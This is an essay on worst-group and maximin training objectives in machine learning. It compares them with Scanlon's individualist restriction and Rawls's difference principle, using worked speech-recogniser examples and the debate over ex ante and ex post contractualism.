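# Worst-group and maximin training objectives and the individualist restriction

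## What the individualist restriction forbids and what a worst-group objective does

A worst-group training objective scores each machine-learning model by its results for the group of people it serves worst, and selects the model with the best score. Most developers instead choose the model with the smallest average error, but a good average can hide very poor results for a small group. Researchers often defend worst-group objectives by citing the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit its least advantaged members. The objectives also resemble the individualist restriction in Thomas Scanlon's moral philosophy, under which small gains to many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint.

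Developers and their critics use that resemblance to argue about whether a system treats minorities acceptably. But the resemblance is loose, because Scanlon writes about persons and the principles they live under, while a worst-group objective is computed from group averages.

### Scanlon's test and the transmitter room

Scanlon, a Harvard philosopher, set out his theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives in full, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Jussi Suikkanen's *Contractualism* explains why the formula uses rejection rather than acceptance. People disagree too much for any principle to win everyone's actual consent, and some self-sacrificing people would consent to principles that are very bad for them, but their consent would not make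 it right to treat them badly.

The test is to imagine what life would be like for different people if everyone adopted a given principle. Suikkanen, following Scanlon, calls each such life a standpoint. Someone who occupies a standpoint can object to the principle because of the burdens it brings there, such as injury, poverty, ill health or lost opportunities. The objection must rest on what Scanlon calls generic reasons, which anybody in that position would have, and not on personal taste. We then compare each person's objection, or complaint, with other people's. If a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden someone else more heavily, I cannot reasonably maintain my objection.

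The philosopher Derek Parfit, who named the individualist restriction, defines it in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*. Under this restriction, anyone who rejects a moral principle must appeal only to what the principle implies for himself or for other individuals. Nobody may add up many people's losses and present the total as one very large complaint.

Scanlon's own example is an accident at a television station. Equipment falls on Jones in the transmitter room and gives him painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast of a football match that a vast audience is watching. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, weighs the viewers' total lost enjoyment against Jones's pain. Suppose, for illustration, that his pain counts for 10,000 and each viewer's disappointment for 1. The utilitarian would then leave Jones where he is if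 more than 10,000 people were watching.

On Scanlon's view, it doesn't matter whether the audience is a thousand or a billion. We compare only the strongest complaint that any single person has against continuing, which is Jones's 10,000, with the strongest that any single person has against stopping, which is some viewer's 1. This is called pairwise comparison. As Suikkanen (2004) explains the rationale in *What We Owe to Many*, no one experiences the combined joy of billions of viewers, so no one could tell Jones how bad it would be to lose it. He states the resulting rule as choosing the act whose most serious individual complaint is smallest, a form that engineers will recognise.

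The individualist restriction still allows adding up burdens within one person's life. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, discusses pollution, where each act does a given person very little harm but the acts together harm that person a great deal. He counts the accumulated burden as that person's own. The same reasoning applies to someone whom a voice assistant mishears forty times a day. Her forty small annoyances make up one complaint, whereas forty people who are each misheard once have forty separate small complaints.

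The strict version has a problem when each person on either side has the same amount at stake. In a well-known case, one swimmer is stranded on a rock and five are stranded on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before the tide covers them both. Each of the six has the same complaint against being left to drown, so pairwise comparison produces a tie, and some philosophers have concluded that the lifeguard should toss a coin. In 1998 Scanlon allowed the number of people on each side to break such ties. He also gave numbers some weight where one harm is nearly as grave as another. Parfit went further and argued, as early as *Justifiability to each person* (2003), that Scanlon should drop the restriction altogether.

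Scanlon has since revised his position, so anyone who cites him should specify which version they mean. In the 2025 paper he calls the strictly pairwise reading, his "bilateral" interpretation, a mistake because it weighs a complaint against only the strongest opposing reason and ignores the reasons of everyone else the principle affects. If the lone swimmer wants to reject a principle that sends the boat to the five, he must consider what each of the five stands to lose. One of their reasons counterbalances his, which leaves four more against rejection. Scanlon keeps what he regards as the core of the restriction, that a reason for rejecting a principle must be one individual's personal reason. He acknowledges that the result is asymmetric, since only reasons against rejecting a principle can add up across people.

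Jones should still be rescued from the transmitter room under the revised version, but for a different reason. Scanlon now argues that a stranger's momentary enjoyment is not relevant to a decision about whether to relieve another person's great pain, so the viewers' enjoyment doesn't count against Jones's pain, however many viewers there are. He admits that he has no general account of relevance, and knows of no satisfactory account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones. Both versions put relieving one person's agony ahead of a trivial benefit to a multitude. The strict version gives definite answers, some of them hard to believe, while the revised one leaves more to judgement when the competing complaints are of roughly comparable weight.

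### Rawls's difference principle

Machine-learning researchers cite Rawls more often than Scanlon. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed that everyone should have the same basic liberties, that people should have fair equality of opportunity, and that social and economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged members of society. The last of these, the difference principle, has the lowest priority, so a society may not trade away basic liberties to benefit its poorest members. Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Scanlon's people, by contrast, know their own circumstances and have to justify themselves to others who know theirs. Economists later condensed Rawls's idea into a rule, maximin, which selects the option that gives the worst-off individual the most. It is uncertain whether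 the idea applies to software. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects that Rawls designed his principles for the "basic structure of society", meaning its major institutions, and leaves open whether they can support a measure of fairness for a single algorithm. Scanlon's test is less exposed to that objection because his principles regulate how people may treat one another.

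### From average loss to worst-group loss

A model here is a procedure that takes an input, such as a recording, and returns an output, such as a line of text. The developer starts with a large family of candidate models that differ only in their internal numbers, and training searches that family for a good one. The search scores candidates using loss, a number that measures how badly a model does on one case or for one person, so lower is better. If a model predicts 3 where the right answer is 5, a common choice is to square the difference, which gives a loss of 4.

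Average-loss training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation, selects the model with the lowest average loss over the training data. Because the number of cases is the same for every candidate, this is also the model with the lowest total loss. The utilitarian in the transmitter room adds up gains and losses in the same way, so very small gains to a large enough majority can decide the result.

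*Machine learning*, a set of lecture notes from Stanford's CS221 course, opens with a real example of this damage. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades project tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three were close to 100 per cent accurate for lighter-skinned men and much less accurate for darker-skinned women.

A worst-group objective changes what the search looks for. The developer first divides the people in the data into groups, a division called the partition, and computes each group's average loss separately. The score for a model is the highest of those averages, and training looks for the model whose highest average is lowest:

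> average-loss training: min over models m of L(m), where L(m) is the mean loss over everyone
>
> worst-group objective: min over models m of [ max over groups g of L(m, g) ], where L(m, g) is the mean loss within group g

This rule is called minimax when stated in losses and maximin when stated in benefits, where higher is better. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a training method for pursuing it when the developer has fixed the groups in advance. Researchers who treat the rule as a standard of fairness between social groups call it minimax group fairness.

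The Stanford notes give an example with six data points and a model that is a straight line through the origin, so training only chooses the slope. A smaller group of two points lies on a line of slope 4, and a larger group of four points lies on a line of slope 1. The model must use the same slope for both groups because the group labels are used only in training and are not an input to the model. Minimizing average loss gives a slope of 1.09, very close to the best slope for the larger group. At that slope, the average squared error is 7.29 over all six points, but it is about 21 for the smaller group and about 0.35 for the larger.

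As the slope rises from there, the smaller group's loss falls and the larger group's rises. The higher of the two losses is smallest where they are equal, at a slope of 1.58. Each group then has an average loss of about 14.6. (The notes print 15.59, but their own data give 14.6.) The smaller group's loss has fallen by about 6.5, the larger group's has risen by about 14, and the average over everyone has doubled. The lecturers comment that the maximum "gives a stronger voice to the minority groups". It plainly does in this example, but the objective doesn't count the increases in the larger group's loss and the overall average.

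People read a worst-group objective as non-aggregative because the size of a group has no effect on its weight. In an average, a group counts in proportion to its numbers. Under the maximum, each group contributes a single figure, so a group of ten with the worst figure determines the outcome even when another group has ten million members. Adding members to the majority makes no difference, just as adding viewers makes no difference in the football match example. Suikkanen describes the individualist restriction as a source of "anti-utilitarian" protections for individuals, against theories that allow a majority to use minorities for its own happiness. Someone who wants to protect minority users could easily take the worst-group formula to be a mathematical version of the same restriction.

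*Bounded Morality* (2026), a paper on the computational structure of moral theories, represents contractualism as a minimum over individuals. It adds up each individual's welfare over time, with later moments discounted, and scores a course of action by the lowest total that anyone receives. This formula is faithful to Scanlon in one respect, since it sums welfare within lives and never across them. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) states in words that a complaint must be personal, individual and generic to count.

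The worst-group objective differs from Suikkanen's rule in two ways. His rule minimises the most serious complaint of any one person, while the worst-group objective minimises the highest average loss of any one group. Replacing complaint with loss leaves something out, because a complaint can concern how a burden came about as well as how heavy it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that hands out burdens by race with one that hands out the same burdens at random. A person can reject the racist principle for the disrespect it shows, even though the burden is identical. A speech recogniser's loss for one speaker measures only how large its errors are, not whether they arose because she had a bad microphone or because the developer never bothered to collect recordings of her accent.

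The change from person to group is harder to notice because a group's average is easily mistaken for a fact about its members. Seeing the difference requires an example with individuals in it.

### Three speech recognisers

A developer is building a speech recogniser for 100 people, 90 with the majority accent and 10 with a minority accent. The loss is the share of a speaker's words that the system gets wrong, so a loss of 0.05 means one word in twenty. The developer has three models to choose from and must release the same one to everybody.

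Model A gives each majority speaker a loss of 0.05 and each minority speaker a loss of 0.40. Model B gives a loss of 0.20 to every majority speaker and to nine of the ten minority speakers, and a loss of 0.70 to the tenth. Model C gives each majority speaker a loss of 0.15 and each minority speaker a loss of 0.30.

The average losses over all 100 people are:

- Model A: (90 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.40) / 100 = (4.5 + 4.0) / 100 = 0.085
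- Model B: (90 × 0.20 + 9 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.70) / 100 = (18.0 + 1.8 + 0.7) / 100 = 0.205
- Model C: (90 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.30) / 100 = (13.5 + 3.0) / 100 = 0.165

The worst-group objective uses the average loss within each group. Everyone in the majority has the same loss under any given model, so the majority's averages are 0.05 under A, 0.20 under B and 0.15 under C. The minority's averages are 0.40 under A, (9 × 0.20 + 0.70) / 10 = 0.25 under B and 0.30 under C. The minority has the higher average loss under all three models, so its averages determine the value of the objective.

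A third rule, the worst-person objective, is to choose the model that minimizes the highest loss of any single individual.

| Model | Average loss | Worst group's average loss | Worst single person's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.085** | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.205 | **0.25** | 0.70 |
| C | 0.165 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

The lowest figure in each column is in bold, and each rule selects a different model. Average-loss training selects A. Compared with C, A lowers the majority's total loss by 90 × 0.10 = 9.0 and raises the minority's by only 10 × 0.10 = 1.0, so its average is lower. If the majority numbered 9,000 instead of 90, A's average would drop to about 0.050, though the losses of the ten minority speakers would be unchanged. The worst-group and worst-person columns would also stay the same, because neither objective depends on the size of the majority, and neither selects A.

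The worst-group objective ranks B above C because the worst group's average error rate is 0.25 under B and 0.30 under C. The worst-person objective ranks C above B because one person's error rate is 0.70 under B. Only nine people do better under B than under C, each by 0.10. The 90 majority speakers each do worse under B by 0.05. The tenth minority speaker's error rate rises from 0.30 under C to 0.70 under B, so the system gets most of her words wrong instead of most of them right.

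A developer who ships B can truthfully say that neither of the other models gives the minority a lower average loss. But the tenth speaker, who belongs to that minority, has the highest loss of anyone under any of the three models. Does the rule that picks B protect minorities in Scanlon's sense, which requires a choice to be justifiable to each person, including her?

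## Choosing between a group's average loss and each person's loss

A developer can defend Model B to the tenth speaker only by adding other people's gains together. In the move from Model C to Model B, she loses 0.40 and each of the other nine speakers gains 0.10. Scanlon's strict test would reject B because her loss is larger than any one person's gain. The worst-group objective selects B because it compares her loss with the other nine speakers' combined gain of 0.90.

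It would select B even if the system got every one of her words wrong. Her loss would then be 1.0, and the minority's average would be (9 × 0.20 + 1.0) / 10 = 0.28, still below C's 0.30. The larger her group, the smaller the gains needed to outweigh her loss. In a group of ten, the other members must each gain a little over 0.044 to outweigh her extra 0.40. In a group of 1,000, they need only gain about 0.0004 each, or four words in ten thousand. As in the transmitter room case, many small gains outweigh one person's large loss, but here the people who gain have the same accent as the person who loses.

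The objective satisfies the restriction between groups, because the majority's much larger total gain under A can't make up for the minority's higher average loss. So other people's small gains can together outweigh a person's loss only if those people belong to her group.

Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, a doctoral thesis on the moral importance of people leading separate lives, gives an example that shows the problem with averaging within a group. A child has a painful disability, and treatment would mean moving to the city and leaving the child's friends behind. The parents may move if the long-term benefit to the child outweighs the loss. But suppose there are two children, and the healthy one would bear the losses while the disabled one got the benefits. Then the parents can't settle the question by adding up gains and losses, because these fall on different children. Steuwer traces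 the point back to Richard Price, who in 1758 objected to treating a whole system of beings as a single being. A group's average loss treats ten speakers this way, as if they were one speaker with some good days and some bad ones.

### When a group can stand for a standpoint

Because Scanlon insists on generic reasons, his theory is less individual than it first appears, which gives defenders of group averages a possible argument. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes how Scanlon applies this to a principle of mutual aid. We ignore the fact that some fortunate family will probably never need help, and consider how important it is to anyone to be able to get help if they need it. A developer might likewise set aside the ten individual voices and ask what the system is like for a speaker with the minority accent.

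Rawls went further in this direction. He judged institutions from the positions of representative people, such as the unskilled worker, and in *A Theory of Justice* he was willing to define the prospects of the least advantaged as an average over their whole class. He admitted that any way of defining the class would be somewhat arbitrary, but defended the arbitrariness on practical grounds. This is a better philosophical precedent for using a group's average loss than anything in Scanlon.

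Generic reasons don't support averaging, because a generic reason describes a position that somebody could occupy. Nobody occupies the minority's average position under Model B, since no speaker has a loss of 0.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that individuals must object on their own behalf and not on behalf of a group. The tenth speaker's own reason is also generic, because a standpoint has to be a situation that we can describe in general terms, even if few people are in it. If Model B fails on her speech because she has a stammer, anyone with that accent and a stammer would have the same reason to object.

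Still, a group's average loss can stand in for its members' losses when each of them is close to it. Under Models A and C, all ten minority speakers have the same loss, so the developer can look at the average or at any one speaker. The choice matters a great deal under Model B, where their losses differ. The developer therefore has to check whether losses are uniform under each candidate model, since someone who checked only Model A would wrongly conclude that the average was safe to use.

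The check comes with a guarantee. Let m* be the model that the worst-group objective selects, and let d be the largest amount by which anyone's loss under m* exceeds the average for his or her group. Then, for any other available model m:

> worst person's loss under m* ≤ worst group's average under m* + d
>
> ≤ worst group's average under m + d
>
> ≤ worst person's loss under m + d

The first line follows from the definition of d. The second holds because no available model has a lower worst-group average than m*, and the third because a group's average can't be higher than the loss of its worst-off member. So if a developer uses the worst-group objective instead of the worst-person objective, the highest individual loss rises by at most d. In the example, d is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, and the actual rise is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If d had been 0.02, the highest individual loss could have risen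 by at most two words in a hundred.

To measure d, a developer needs several recordings from each speaker, labelled by speaker. Group labels alone aren't enough, because a high loss on one recording may be due to a slammed door rather than the speaker. If d is large, the developer can redraw the groups, or argue that the spread within the group is a matter of luck and that its members would have accepted the gamble.

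### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Suppose nobody knows before the release which minority speaker Model B will fail. Each of the ten then has a 90% chance of a loss of 0.20 and a 10% chance of a loss of 0.70, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.25. Each person's expected loss is 0.30 under C and 0.40 under A, so all ten would choose B, including the one it will fail.

B would not have unanimous support, since it is the worst of the three models for the 90 majority speakers. But if a person's complaint is as large as their expected loss, B can be defended on the ground that it gives the person with the worst prospect a better one than either alternative would. The average that looked like an illegitimate adding up of losses is now a fact about each minority speaker separately. This is a much better defence than the one from generic reasons.

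It depends on judging complaints ex ante, by people's prospects before chance plays out. The alternative is to judge them ex post, by what finally happens to people. An ex post contractualist knows that somebody will end up with a loss of 0.70 under B, gives that person a complaint of full strength, and selects C. Contractualists have argued about the two readings for years, and Scanlon has moved from the ex post reading towards the ex ante one. Rüger (2018) reports in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that Scanlon credited the change to an early version of an article by the philosopher Johann Frick.

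*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) has become the standard defence of the ex ante view, and Rüger sets out its main case before attacking it. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we must choose one of three vaccines for all of them. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of getting no protection, so about a thousand will die. The third fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail the other thousand, whom we can already identify by their genes.

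Everyone agrees that the first vaccine is better than the third, because no child's complaint about a paralysed leg is as serious as a named child's complaint about being left to die. The dispute is about the second. Frick considers one child, Ann, for whom full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for her and the first a value of 8, so someone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same is true of every other child, and no child's interests conflict with another's at the time of the decision. So we should give them all the second vaccine, and we can tell the parents of any child who dies that we did what was best for that child on the evidence we had. An ex post contractualist has to choose the first vaccine and leave a million children with a paralysed leg, because at least one child will almost certainly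 die if we choose the second.

Another problem for the ex post view, as James presents it, is that most public policies create some risk of serious harm, so very little will be permissible if those who are actually harmed can object at full strength. The worst-off user of almost any software could veto its release. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, adds that the ex post view makes a policy's permissibility depend on how many people a single decision covers. In the paper's example, polluted water will cause every Californian to lose a little finger unless the state adds a chemical, which carries an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death for each resident. With 40 million residents, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will die. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000, the chance is just over 1 per cent. The ex post view could therefore forbid the state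 to add the chemical but allow every county to add it, though each resident runs the same risk either way. By the same reasoning, a developer could make an unacceptable recogniser acceptable by releasing it one small town at a time.

These are strong arguments for judging by prospects, and if they applied to Model B, the tenth speaker would have to accept her bad luck. But in most of these cases it is not yet determined who will be harmed, whereas the tenth speaker already has the voice that Model B will fail to recognise.

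Rüger builds his objection on cases like hers. In such a case, doctors test all the children for the gene that makes the third vaccine useless, find exactly a thousand carriers, and then lose the records linking results to names. Each child's chance of death, as far as anyone can tell, is now 0.1 per cent. On Frick's view, this vaccine must now be permissible, like the second one, although it was forbidden while the list of names existed. Rüger sees no reason why losing the list should make it permissible to leave the same thousand children to die.

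In Frick's other case, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. He will either shoot at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the 25 strong ones, leaving their occupants with scars that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the weak box, every contractualist will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if we let the villain shoot at the weak box and 9.52 if we don't, so on Frick's view we should let the person inside it die.

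That result depends on the number of people in the strong boxes. With 20 of them the two options are equal, with fewer the ex ante view favours saving the person in the weak box, and with more it favours sacrificing her. What each hostage stands to suffer is the same in every case. The number of speakers matters in the same way for the recogniser. If the minority had five members, and B rather than C meant a gain of 0.10 for four of them and a loss of 0.40 for the fifth, B and C would give the group the same average. Adding a sixth speaker who gained 0.10 would tip the decision towards B, against the one speaker it fails. Frick describes his method as counting the numbers without aggregating, but Rüger thinks this is the kind of trade-off that contractualists set out to avoid.

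Steuwer agrees with Rüger about unnamed victims but proposes a different remedy. He would discount a complaint only for objective chance, when the outcome is still open, and not for our ignorance of an outcome that is already settled. Before a fair coin toss, for example, the chance of heads is one half. Once someone has tossed the coin and covered it, we still give heads a probability of one half, but only because we don't know how it landed. Someone who loses because of a future toss is unlucky, but someone whose covered coin has already landed against them was going to lose whatever anyone believed, and Steuwer calls such a victim doomed.

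One of Steuwer's examples, adapted from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, closely resembles choosing a single model for everybody. A doctor has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases, and she must give both the same treatment. She doesn't know who has which disease. If she considers only their names, each is equally likely to have either disease, and their interests seem to coincide. But she knows that their diseases differ and that what helps one patient will harm the other. Steuwer says she should not deceive herself into thinking there is no conflict.

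On this view, Model B is like a coin that has already been tossed but is still covered. The random numbers that training starts from may have helped to decide which speaker B would fail, but by the day of release, her voice and the finished model together determine the outcome. She can therefore object to a loss of 0.70 rather than to a one-in-ten chance of it. If B instead failed a speaker only when a lorry happened to pass, and lorries passed everyone equally often, no speaker would be bound to be failed, and expected loss would be a fair measure of each speaker's complaint.

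Rüger thinks a moral theory shouldn't depend on whether objective chances exist, and if the laws of physics settle everything in advance, every coin may be a covered one. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level of description. We could know everything about people and coins, though not about particles, and still be unable to predict the next toss. This reply seems adequate for the lorry case, but it doesn't help B, because we can check B's errors on a given voice at a very ordinary level of description, by playing it a recording.

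Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* tries to combine the two readings by proposing that people's objections should take in both the harms that actually occur and the risks people have to live under. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why the victims of permissible risks should be compensated afterwards. Most people would say that B's developer still owes the tenth speaker something, even if only some work on a model that understands her. On a purely ex ante account, though, the developer has nothing more to justify once the release was fair to everyone's prospects.

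### Which facts about a person to count

A person's expected loss under a model depends on what we count as known about her, and this can change which model she should want. Suppose the developer learns that the speaker with the 0.70 loss under B is one of the two minority speakers over the age of 70. Each of those two now has an even chance of a loss of 0.20 or 0.70 under B, so each has an expected loss of 0.45. The table shows how the tenth speaker's expected loss changes as the developer takes more facts about her into account.

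| Facts counted about the tenth speaker | Expected loss under A | Under B | Under C | Best model for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is one of the 100 users | **0.085** | 0.205 | 0.165 | A |
| She has the minority accent | 0.40 | **0.25** | 0.30 | B |
| She has the minority accent and is over 70 | 0.40 | 0.45 | **0.30** | C |
| How each model handles her own recordings | 0.40 | 0.70 | **0.30** | C |

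The top row gives the averages over the whole population. If a developer takes into account only that people are users, everyone has the same prospect, everyone should prefer A, and the ex ante argument becomes an argument for average-loss training. The economist John Harsanyi argued similarly in the 1950s that a person with an equal chance of being anybody would choose the society with the highest average well-being. The second row gives the worst-group objective and the last row gives the worst-person objective. A developer could defend any of the three rules as minimising the highest expected loss of any individual. The rules differ in how much information about individuals the developer may use.

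This makes it hard to use the ex ante view to defend group averages in particular, since it supports them only if there is a reason to count accent and nothing else about people. Someone who refuses to count accent can use the same argument for A, and the minority can hardly reply that information about people doesn't matter.

James defends the ex ante view but doesn't think better prospects for everyone are enough to justify a policy. The policy must also leave no one with a reasonable complaint about the particular risks they have to run. In his view, how much information counts depends on who is deciding. A driver on the way to a shop may ignore the tiny risk of killing someone, but an authority that sets traffic rules for thousands of such trips can see the pattern and has to take account of it. A company that releases a speech recogniser to many people is much more like the authority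 than the driver.

Frick answers that we may rely on a rough prospect when a better one would be impossible or unreasonably difficult to obtain. Steuwer objects that contractualism asks whether a choice could be justified to each person, which is already an idealised question, so the difficulty of finding out who she is shouldn't matter. But even on Frick's more permissive standard, the developer of B has a weak excuse. The ten minority speakers are in the test data, and a few lines of code would give each one's error rate, so a developer who reports only the group's average has chosen not to check the individual rates.

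The excuse is better for members of the public whose voices nobody has recorded. A developer may know from test results that B will work very badly for about one minority speaker in ten, but have no affordable way to tell which ones. Frick would allow B here if the expected losses favoured it. Steuwer and the ex post contractualists would not, since those speakers' voices already determine how well B will work for them. I would side with Steuwer as far as the fixed model goes, if only because a developer who knows that B works badly for one speaker in ten also knows that a search for the reason is likely to find one.

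### Drawing a model by lot

Some algorithms for the worst-group objective also introduce chance deliberately. They return several models with a probability attached to each, and the developer is meant to choose among them at random. Suppose Model P gives everyone in the first group a loss of 0 and everyone in the second a loss of 0.4, while Model Q does the reverse. Either model alone has a worst-group loss of 0.4. If the developer chooses P with probability p and Q otherwise, the first group's expected loss is 0.4 × (1 − p) and the second's is 0.4 × p. The larger expected loss is smallest when p is one half, which gives both groups an expected loss of 0.2.

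What that 0.2 means for people depends on when the developer draws. With a single draw for everyone, one group has a loss of 0.4 for as long as the system is in use and the other has none. On the ex post view, this is no improvement on releasing P. But the draw gives both groups an equal chance of avoiding the burden, and Steuwer, following the philosopher John Broome, holds that a loser who had a real chance of winning has a weaker complaint than one who had none. He says that a lottery decided by participants' unknown birthdays creates only ignorance, not a real chance, and a computer's "random" choice may be no better if it comes from a formula and a number stored weeks before.

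The single draw is harder to defend if the developer could instead release a third model, Model R, which gives everyone a loss of 0.25. Before the draw, each person does better with the lottery, which gives them an expected loss of 0.2. After the draw, the developer is about to release a model that gives one group a loss of 0.4, when R would give everyone 0.25. Frick's Decomposition Test requires each act in a sequence to be justifiable to everyone at the time of that act, so a fair selection at the start doesn't excuse what follows. The losing group can object to the release even though its members would have welcomed the draw.

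Steuwer illustrates the test with a wartime story that its source could not confirm. Pilots at an air base had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under another plan, half of them, chosen by lot, would have flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the rest would have stayed safe. Each pilot's chance of survival would have doubled to one in two, but the plan was rejected. Once the lots were drawn, the commanders would have had to send particular men to certain death.

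Making a new random draw for each decision avoids much of this problem when each person faces many small decisions. If the recogniser picks P or Q at random for every sentence, a speaker in either group has a loss of 0.4 on about half of her sentences and 0 on the others. Over 100 sentences, her average loss will be between 0.16 and 0.24 about 95 per cent of the time. This is close to the expected 0.2, so the procedure is acceptable on both readings of contractualism. Adding up her losses doesn't violate the individualist restriction, because they all fall on the same person.

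Repeated draws help less when people face a decision only once. If a lender draws a new model for each applicant, about half of each group will get the model that serves their group badly, and most will never apply again. The losses fall on both groups, but each person who gets the worse model for their group still has a loss of 0.4, and two applicants with identical files may get different answers only because of the draw.

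A lottery can even give each minority speaker the 0.25 loss that Model B achieved only as a group average. Suppose there are ten versions of B, each failing a different minority speaker, and a system picks one at random for every sentence. Each minority speaker would have a loss of 0.70 on about a tenth of her sentences and 0.20 on the rest. Her average over time would be about 0.25, which is better than the 0.30 that C gives her, and no one would have to lose so that others could gain. But this works only because the ten versions fail different people. A person's expected loss under a lottery is a weighted average of her losses under the models in it, so it can't be lower than her loss under the best of them for her. If every version fails the same speaker, perhaps because nobody who sounds like her was in the training data, choosing among them at random won't help her.

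## Deciding which groups the objective protects

A developer who adopts a worst-group objective still has to decide what the groups are. That decision determines which of the three speech recognisers everybody gets. Suppose the 100 speakers are 50 men and 50 women, with 45 majority and five minority speakers of each sex, and the tenth minority speaker is a woman. The table gives the worst group's average loss for four ways of dividing these speakers.

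| Groups | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one group | **0.085** | 0.205 | 0.165 | A |
| Men; women | **0.085** | 0.21 | 0.165 | A |
| Majority accent; minority accent | 0.40 | **0.25** | 0.30 | B |
| Majority accent; nine minority speakers; the tenth alone | 0.40 | 0.70 | **0.30** | C |

If everyone is in one group, there is only one average loss to minimise, so the objective selects A, as average-loss training does. Dividing people by accent gives B, and giving the tenth speaker her own group gives C. Dividing them by sex gives A again, because both sexes contain the two accents in the same proportions and each group closely resembles the whole population. A developer could then truthfully claim to have trained for the worse-served sex even though the minority speakers had gained nothing.

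Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, define the objective for any number of groups. With one group it is average-loss training, and with a separate group for every person it becomes the worst-person objective. All other partitions fall in between. A group's average always lies between the averages of its parts, so splitting a group can raise a model's worst-group loss or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. For any model, therefore:

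> average over everyone ≤ worst group's average ≤ worst person's loss

The objective can protect the tenth speaker even if she shares a group with other minority speakers. If the group has n members in all, its average loss under B is 0.20 + 0.50/n. That is above C's 0.30 when n is four or less, equal to it when n is five, and below it when n is larger. So the objective is sure to protect her only if somebody has thought of a description that fits her and at most three others.

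### Protected attributes and their combinations

Developers usually start with attributes that anti-discrimination law protects, such as race and sex, or with labels already in the data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, note that medical studies often use only "white" and "non-white", "men" and "women", or a few broad age bands. They cite research on clinical risk models whose performance often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, notes that a list of protected attributes leaves out groups that may need protection but aren't yet recognised by law.

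A short list of protected groups can also hide bad treatment of a combination of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. In their example, half the population is black and half is white, and half of each race is male. A classifier that accepts only black men and white women accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but it rejects every black woman and every white man.

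The same thing can happen with losses. Suppose a recogniser's users are younger men, older men, younger women and older women, with 25 of each. Model D gives younger men and older women a loss of 0.10, and older men and younger women a loss of 0.40. Model E gives everyone a loss of 0.28. If the developer's groups are men, women, younger people and older people, each group has an average loss of 0.25 under D and 0.28 under E, so D scores better on the objective. If the groups are the four combinations of age and sex, the worst group's loss is 0.40 under D and 0.28 under E, so E scores better.

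Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports from follow-up experiments that common fairness techniques often meet their targets for each attribute separately while treating groups defined by combinations of attributes very unequally.

The remedy is to let groups overlap. One speaker can then count as a woman, an older person, someone with the minority accent and an older woman with that accent, and the objective minimises the highest average loss of any group. Diana and colleagues' method allows this. Training a separate model for each group instead requires every person to belong to exactly one group.

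### What small groups cost

Combining attributes soon produces some very small groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an illustrative count for an audit in Europe. Three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups, even without age. If the audit's participants numbered 10,000 and were spread evenly, each group would have about four members.

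Protecting more groups requires surprisingly little extra data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) studies a related goal, that a model's predictions be statistically accurate within every group at once. The part of its data requirement that depends on the number of groups grows only logarithmically. Going from 2 groups to 2,592, a 1,296-fold increase, makes this part about 11 times as large.

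Including small groups greatly increases the amount of data a developer needs. Diana and colleagues prove a limit on how far a group's loss among new people can differ from its loss in the training data. The limit shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of people sampled from the group, so the smallest group accounts for most of the uncertainty about the worst-group loss. A developer needs to sample about four times as many members of a group to halve the uncertainty about its loss.

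Long lists of groups also require a lot of computation. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group within a rich family of possible groups is as hard as a standard learning problem that no known method solves quickly in every case. But ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice. The researchers used them on a dataset about communities and crime to check every group that a weighted combination of 18 protected attributes could define.

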